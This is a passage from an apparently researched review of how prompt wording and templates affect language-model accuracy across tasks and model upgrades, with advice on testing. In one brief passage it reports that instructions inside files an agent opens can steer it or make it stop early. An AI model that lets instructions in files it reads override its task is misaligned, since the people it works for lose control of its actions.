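- The model either gave a mark directly, assessed three aspects of the essay before combining them, or chose a grade band first and then a mark within it.

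All combinations together make 27 prompts per model. Corsi and colleagues measured the error as the root mean square difference from the human marks, which counts large errors more heavily:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(m_j-h_j)^2}$$

Here $m_j$ is the model's mark for essay $j$ and $h_j$ is the examiner's. The baseline for comparison is a rule that gives every essay the average mark.

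| University | Lowest error | Highest error | Error of the trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

The marks were closer to the examiners' than the trivial rule's were with the best prompt and model, but further away with the worst. At university A, the share of essays in the correct grade band fell from 74.1% to 48.1%.

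The best and worst results in each row come from different models, so these gaps of about four to five marks combine the difference between prompts with the difference between, say, Gemini and Claude. Corsi and colleagues suggest that a prompt may shift every mark by only two or three points and that such small biases add up to the gap. But shifting all marks by three points changes the root mean square error by at most three, and usually by less, so something else must contribute. The change of model is an obvious candidate.

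Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that selection also inflates the gaps, because they chose the best and worst results from many combinations, using about 50 essays per university. They have set aside another 611 essays to test whether the chosen prompts still work on new material.

The models responded to different parts of the prompt. The marking criteria accounted for 57% of the variance in Gemini's error across prompts. The way of reaching a mark accounted for 35% for GPT and 32% for Claude, and the information about the distribution accounted for another 24% for Claude. These shares are rough because each model was tested on only 27 prompts. The 95% interval for GPT's 35% runs from 8% to 60%.

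Those percentages divide up each model's own variation, so they do not show which model varied most, but a separate analysis of the individual marks does. In that analysis, the prompt explained 2.0% of the variation for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT. The essay mattered far more than the prompt for all three.

The best prompt also depended on the university. Gemini did best at university A with the full marking scheme and at university C with no criteria, although the other two parts of the prompt were the same in both cases. This resembles the older finding that a template that suits one model often suits another poorly, but the cause may be different. A marking scheme gives the model new information, and asking it to assess three aspects separately changes how it does the task. The experiment therefore varies the task along with the prompt. It includes no pure paraphrases and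 no older models, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the improvement that Rabanser and colleagues measured.

### Medical questions

In medicine, an answer that changes with the prompt could change a diagnosis. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models (BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Although the study is from 2026, it covers no current model. ClinicalBERT and BioBERT are of an older type that mainly classifies text and does not write replies.

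Alkaeed changed the questions in two ways. In the first, a program replaced each medical term it found with the closest available synonym, such as "pyrexia" for "fever". In the second, it rearranged or rephrased whole sentences. The models usually handled simple substitutions but often failed when the sentence structure changed or the question contained misleading cues.

In one example, the prompt describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and asks for the most likely diagnosis in JSON with the fields "answer" and "explanation". With the original wording, the model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and used the right fields. When some words were changed, it gave the same diagnosis but called the first field "My answer is". When the sentences were changed, it chose pulmonary edema and again used the wrong fields.

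The second reply is medically correct, but a hospital program that looks for a field called "answer" would not find one. The third is medically wrong. Alkaeed records the two kinds of failure separately.

The study is weaker on whether the questions kept their meaning. The program judged similarity by comparing numerical representations of the texts, which can be similar even when the meanings differ. For example, Alkaeed gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", which is the act of listening with one. Some prompts were also deliberately misleading, so they tested resistance to false information rather than stability under rewording.

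Alkaeed also summarizes an earlier test, RAmBLA, in which irrelevant sentences lowered Mistral's performance by 38% and LLaMA2-7B's by 20%, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were steadier. RAmBLA compares small and large models of about the same period, and the extra sentences add content to the prompt. Neither test compares a medical model with its successor.

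## What the evidence means for deployment

Organizations running the same model can face quite different risks from template dependence, depending on whether the template, the wording of users' requests, or the model changes after launch.

### What changes after launch

If a company sorts support tickets with one fixed template, template dependence causes no variation from one day to the next. A poor initial template may lower accuracy somewhat, but after that the dependence matters only when the template changes. A manager might add a category, or a programmer might change the reply from plain text to JSON. The edit should affect only a few tickets, but it can change the answers to others. An update to the software that assembles the prompt may also change the template accidentally by altering a separator or a line break.

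When users word their own requests, the operator controls only part of the prompt. If an assistant tells customers whether they qualify for a refund, and the flip rate between two common phrasings is 5%, about 500 of every 10,000 customers would get a right answer with one phrasing and a wrong one with the other. Some of those flips would be run-to-run noise, and average accuracy might not reveal any of them. One remedy is a form where customers pick the product and the reason from a list, and a program inserts their choices into a fixed template. A majority vote over several versions of the prompt may also help, though it requires extra calls to the model.

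Anyone who deploys a model will eventually have to run an old prompt on a new model, because providers withdraw old ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and promised to keep it available only until the same date in 2026. A small spread across templates on one model doesn't make the switch safe, because a new model could give the same answers under every template and still answer differently from its predecessor.

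### Old prompts on newer models

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested whether techniques that helped an older model also helped its successor. They took 218 Python functions from real software projects and asked six models to write each one from a description. The projects' own tests decided whether the code was correct. Each task came in five versions:

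- The plain request contained only the task and an instruction to reply with one block of code.
- The second version added two worked examples.
- The third told the model to think carefully and explain its answer step by step.
- The fourth combined the step-by-step instruction with examples of right and wrong explanations.
- The fifth told the model to reason step by step and to express the steps in code.

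Running every prompt three times on every model produced 19,620 replies. Rudyk and colleagues then removed 23 tasks that each had at least one reply without usable code, usually because the reply contained no code at all. The table shows how many of the remaining 195 tasks each model solved, averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Plain request | Worked examples | Step by step | Right and wrong explanations | Reasoning in code |
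|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 88.3 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 90.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 71.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 89.0 | 76.0 |

Rudyk and colleagues concluded that structured prompts help newer GPT models less, or even hurt them, while Qwen models continue to benefit. The conclusion about GPT rests mainly on worked examples, which gained about eight tasks on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only two on GPT-4o. Examples of right and wrong explanations helped GPT-4o slightly more than they helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two techniques had already lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score.

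Worked examples and explanations made Qwen2 worse but Qwen2.5 better, so the benefit first appeared in the newer model. The Qwen models are the only pair known to be the same size. Mistral Large has 123 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as Mistral 7B, which could explain much of the difference between them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 90 tasks with its best prompt, which used worked examples. A developer who kept that prompt after upgrading to GPT-4o would have seen the score fall to 85. The upgrade would have seemed to make performance worse, although GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the plain request. Switching to the prompt with right and wrong explanations would have brought the score back to 90.

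All these differences are small. GPT-4o solved 88, 85 and 82 tasks in three runs of the same prompt with worked examples, and Rudyk and colleagues did not test the gains for statistical significance. Part of the best prompt's lead on an old model is also due to luck, so the lead would probably shrink in any new test. The models are also old, because Rudyk and colleagues used only models whose training data ended before February 2024 to limit the chance that the data included the tasks.

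The study partly repeats earlier work by Khojah and colleagues. On the same 195 tasks and the three prompts that both studies used, GPT-4o scored on average 6.5 points lower in the repeat, a larger change than most of the prompts made. A different version of GPT-4o under the same name could explain the drop, as could different settings.

### A doubtful result about GPT-5

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reported a stronger effect, which he called the "Prompting Inversion". He tested three OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the bare question, a request to think step by step, and a strict prompt. In the strict prompt, he told the model to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid common sense.

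| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | "GPT-5", 100 problems | "GPT-5", 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Strict | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

The strict prompt did best on the two older models and no better than the bare question on the newest one. Khan argues that rules which kept GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions led the newer model to read problems too literally. For example, one problem describes a phone as "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. The expected answer is two years, but under the strict rules the newer model added twice the age to the original year and got three.

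The paper identifies its newest model as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01". That date is ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it isn't clear which model Khan tested. The result cannot count as evidence about GPT-5 until someone repeats it with a model confirmed to be GPT-5.

The strict prompt's four-point advantage on GPT-4o comes from four problems that the model solved only with that prompt. If the two prompts were equally good, all four would favor the same prompt by chance one time in eight. In one example, the paper also gives 18 as the right continuation of the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and marks 17 as wrong. The gaps in that sequence are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next number should be 17.

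The scoring may also favor the strict prompt, which asks for the label "Final Answer:". When a reply has neither that label nor a special mathematical marker, the program takes the last number as the answer. Khan notes that this rule extracts 40 from "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)".

The gap on the full set is harder to dismiss, with 48 errors under the step-by-step prompt and 79 under the strict one. That difference would be significant no matter how many problems the model got wrong under both prompts. The extra rules probably made the model, whichever it was, less accurate than a simple request for steps did.

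### Needing fewer tricks is not the same as ignoring the template

Adding worked examples, step-by-step instructions or strict rules to a prompt changes more than its template, so a model that no longer benefits from these additions may still depend on the template.

Suppose an old model scores 60% on a plain request and 80% when the prompt includes worked examples, while a new model scores 90% either way. The new model doesn't need the examples, but it still depends on the template if its score drops to 80% when the same plain request is written in JSON. If the old model scores 60% in both formats, it depends less on the template than the new model does, even though it benefits more from examples.

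Following instructions more closely can reduce the effect of a paraphrase, since two instructions with the same meaning should lead to the same behavior. But it can also increase the effect of an outdated instruction. A line such as "check every answer three times" may do little harm in a prompt for a model that mostly ignores it. A newer model may actually check everything three times, which makes the system slower and more expensive.

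### What developers tell their customers

Companies that make the models describe this change in their own guides. In 2025 Anthropic told developers that it had trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones, so customers who liked how older models went beyond the request might now have to ask for that. Its 2026 guide to moving to Claude Opus 5 adds that models since Opus 4.7 take prompts more literally than Opus 4.6 did. They do not extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests the user didn't make. For instance, if a template says to write the date in the first row as 2026-10-07, an older model might use that format in every row, while a newer one might use it only in the first.

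OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 in similar terms, as a model that interprets prompts "in a literal and thorough manner". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than any of the company's earlier models, but warns that it can be more sensitive to instructions in files it can open. Unclear or conflicting guidance in such a file may cause it to stop work early. OpenAI therefore recommends checking these files for instructions that could influence the model. For an agent, such instructions are in effect part of the template, even though nobody typed them into the prompt.

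Instructions that helped older models can make newer ones perform worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, older prompts often spell out the whole process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the extra detail can lead to mechanical answers or keep the model from finding a better approach. OpenAI advises saving words such as "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions. Similarly, Anthropic says that Opus 5 already checks its own work, so old instructions to do so make it check too much.

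Some changes between models have nothing to do with the prompt's wording. A request that doesn't specify whether to use reasoning runs without it on Opus 4.8 but with it on Opus 5. The output limit covers both reasoning and reply, so a limit that suited Opus 4.8 may cut off Opus 5's answers. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier OpenAI models to ask a question before it continues, and the question ends the job if the process is automated and nobody is there to reply.

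The guides differ on how much of an old prompt to keep. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says existing Opus 4.8 prompts work well without changes. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's advice to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for" and start with the smallest prompt that does the job. Yet OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* recommends starting from the old prompt, changing the model's name and making only the smallest edits needed. OpenAI's earlier *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* suggested a light rewrite where the old prompt compensated for weaker instruction following.

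Most of a carefully built prompt can become unnecessary within a few model generations. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for models such as Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This evidence covers one product and comes from its maker's own tests.

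Practitioners had noticed similar problems before these guides appeared. In *You should be rewriting your prompts*, Leiter (2025) draws on his work on v0, a tool that generates web applications, to argue that developers overfit prompts to one model. An XML prompt in the style Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 worked much worse with GPT-4. One open model did best when the most relevant supplied passage came last, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did best when it came first. Leiter reports experience rather than measurements, and his examples compare different companies' models more than successive versions.

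The developers also give advice in their guides without stating how much accuracy an unchanged prompt typically loses. They have seen far more use of these models than any outside researcher, but they have a product to sell. Anthropic's assurance that old prompts work well makes an upgrade more attractive. One reason to take OpenAI's warning seriously is that it makes an upgrade less attractive.

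### Small losses over many steps

A difference of one percentage point can be trivial in a single answer and serious in a long task. If an agent needs $k$ correct steps and succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^k$. For 50 steps,

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61,\qquad 0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

A template that lowers success per step from 99% to 98% would therefore lower the share of completed tasks from about 61% to 36%.

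The steps in real tasks are rarely independent. An agent that notices an error can try again. If it repairs half of its errors before they do any damage, its success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, and the share of tasks it completes rises from 36% to 61%. Errors also tend to occur together. Suppose an awkward template makes an agent misread 2% of tasks so badly that every step fails, and causes no errors in the other 98%. Average success per step is still 98%, but the agent completes 98% of the tasks instead of 36%.

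The calculation can also be too optimistic. Later steps may be harder because the agent has more text to keep track of, so a success rate measured on short tasks may overstate performance on long ones. Multiplying step rates can therefore warn of failures, but it doesn't predict their frequency well. It's better to run whole tasks and count how many the agent completes, as Rabanser and colleagues did when they reworded users' requests.

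### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose an upgrade makes 4% of answers worse and 2% better, for a net loss of 2 points. To detect the loss, a team can run the same cases through the old and new versions and compare them case by case. As in McNemar's test, only cases whose mark changes count. With $b$ as the share that gets worse and $c$ the share that gets better, the number of cases needed is roughly

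$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has really changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of the assumed size. Here

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\times 0.06}{0.02^2}=1{,}176$$

or about 1,200 cases. With 200 cases, the team would detect the same loss only about one time in five. Many in-house tests are probably no larger than that, so "no measurable loss" on such a test may mean very little.

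The number of cases a test needs depends on how many answers flip as well as on the size of the loss. If 2% of answers got worse and none got better, about 400 cases would be enough to detect the net loss of 2 points. If 10% got worse and 8% got better, the net loss would be the same, but the test would need about 3,500 cases. Averaging the marks from several runs of each case reduces the number needed.

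If each version answers each case once, the team only has to mark the cases where the two answers differ, rather than all 2,400 replies. When the answers match, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. In the original example, the team would need to mark the 72 or so cases where one version is right and the other is wrong, plus those where the versions give different wrong answers. This shortcut works for categories, numbers and other short answers, but not for summaries or letters, which nearly always differ in wording. It also doesn't measure how accurate either version is overall.

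### A testing procedure

The following steps cover all three kinds of change, though not every system needs all of them.

1. Collect cases from real use and check them for shortcuts. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found that their prepared copy of one test had the correct answer in position A for all 500 questions. A model that always chose A would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, it would have scored 23.8%.

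2. Sample templates. Ten versions that colleagues might plausibly write are more informative than ten strange ones. All of them should ask for the same thing and give the same help. If users word their own requests, collect different real phrasings of the same request instead.

3. Run each identical prompt at least three times. Setting the temperature to 0 is no substitute. Anthropic notes that this never guaranteed identical outputs, and neither Opus 5 nor GPT-6 Astra now lets developers lower the temperature.

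4. Report the average accuracy, the accuracy with the worst template, and the flip rate between templates alongside the flip rate between repeats.

5. Validate the output format. A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields and values a reply may contain, and a program can check every reply against it before using the answer. Many providers can also force the model to keep to a schema. Count format failures and wrong answers separately.

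6. Pin the model version, which means requesting a fixed version instead of a name that the provider can later attach to another model. Record the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the output limit and the tool descriptions as well.

7. Retest at every upgrade, and start before the provider withdraws the old model, since a comparison needs both.

Pinning a model version only postpones the work, and it may be impossible in some products. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation describes GPT-5 as a system in which a router sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Repeated runs can detect some of the resulting variation, but nobody outside OpenAI can hold it constant.

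When a team upgrades to a new model, the most useful comparison tests the old model with the old prompt, the new model with the old prompt, and the new model with a revised prompt. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* likewise recommends running existing prompts unchanged first, to establish a baseline. Suppose the three scores are 88%, 85% and 90%. A team that skipped the second test would see a 2-point gain and conclude that the upgrade was safe. It would not learn that the new model does worse with the old prompt, which matters if other departments use prompts in the same style.

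The revised prompt should be shorter where the old one made up for an earlier model's weaknesses. Removing those instructions in small groups shows which ones still matter. The final score should come from cases that nobody used while editing.

A team choosing between models should test each one with several prompts. Manik and Wang compared seven open models on four tests with three prompting strategies, and found that the models' ranking changed with the strategy. The best overall combination was Gemma-4-26B-A4B with a plain request, but on the corrected version of the test with the answers in position A, the same model did best with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Some of Phi-4-Reasoning's apparent failures were replies in which the scoring program could find no final answer. A team deploying that model would need a different prompt or a better scoring program to judge its mathematics.

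### Cost against stakes

The calls to the model are fairly cheap. With three runs per case, testing ten templates on 300 cases takes 9,000 calls, and comparing two versions on 1,200 cases takes another 7,200. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. At 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call, both tests together cost about $280. If the model reasons at length and produces 5,000 output tokens per call, the total rises to about $2,100.

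People's time costs more. If an expert needs five minutes to establish the correct answer to a case, 1,200 cases take 100 hours. Marking only the cases where two versions disagree could cut that to about a day. The team can also reuse the cases at the next upgrade, as long as they still resemble the system's real work.

Whether the full procedure is worthwhile depends mainly on how many decisions the system makes and how much harm a wrong one does. Suppose an office that decides a million benefit claims a year makes the same upgrade, with 4% of answers worse and 2% better. The upgrade would turn 40,000 correct decisions into wrong ones and 20,000 wrong ones into correct ones. The full procedure would take little effort compared with the harm from those errors, and the office should also have people review uncertain cases. In a tool that drafts 500 internal meeting summaries a year, the upgrade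 would make 20 summaries worse and 10 better. Building a test with 1,200 cases would take far longer than correcting the drafts.

For low-stakes work of this kind, a single sensible template is now enough. In tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, the best models of 2025 varied by only a few points across ordinary formats, and Hua and colleagues found even less variation when a judge read the replies. People who read a draft themselves are even more forgiving than a judge, because they don't mind whether an answer begins with "The answer is". Explaining the task clearly is probably a better use of time than trying out separators and capital letters.

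A sensible template states the task and the desired form of the reply, uses an ordinary layout with line breaks between examples, and leaves out instructions that nobody can explain. Odd choices can still greatly lower scores, as the question mark between examples did for GPT-4o. Small open models need more care because their scores still vary much more with the format.

Even a low-stakes system is worth a quick check after each upgrade, such as running 20 typical requests and reading the replies. A fault that spoils a third of all replies will almost certainly appear in that sample, but one that spoils 2% has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing. If users read every draft before sending it, they can catch most of the remaining errors. If the replies go straight into another program, nobody will read them, and the operator needs the larger test.
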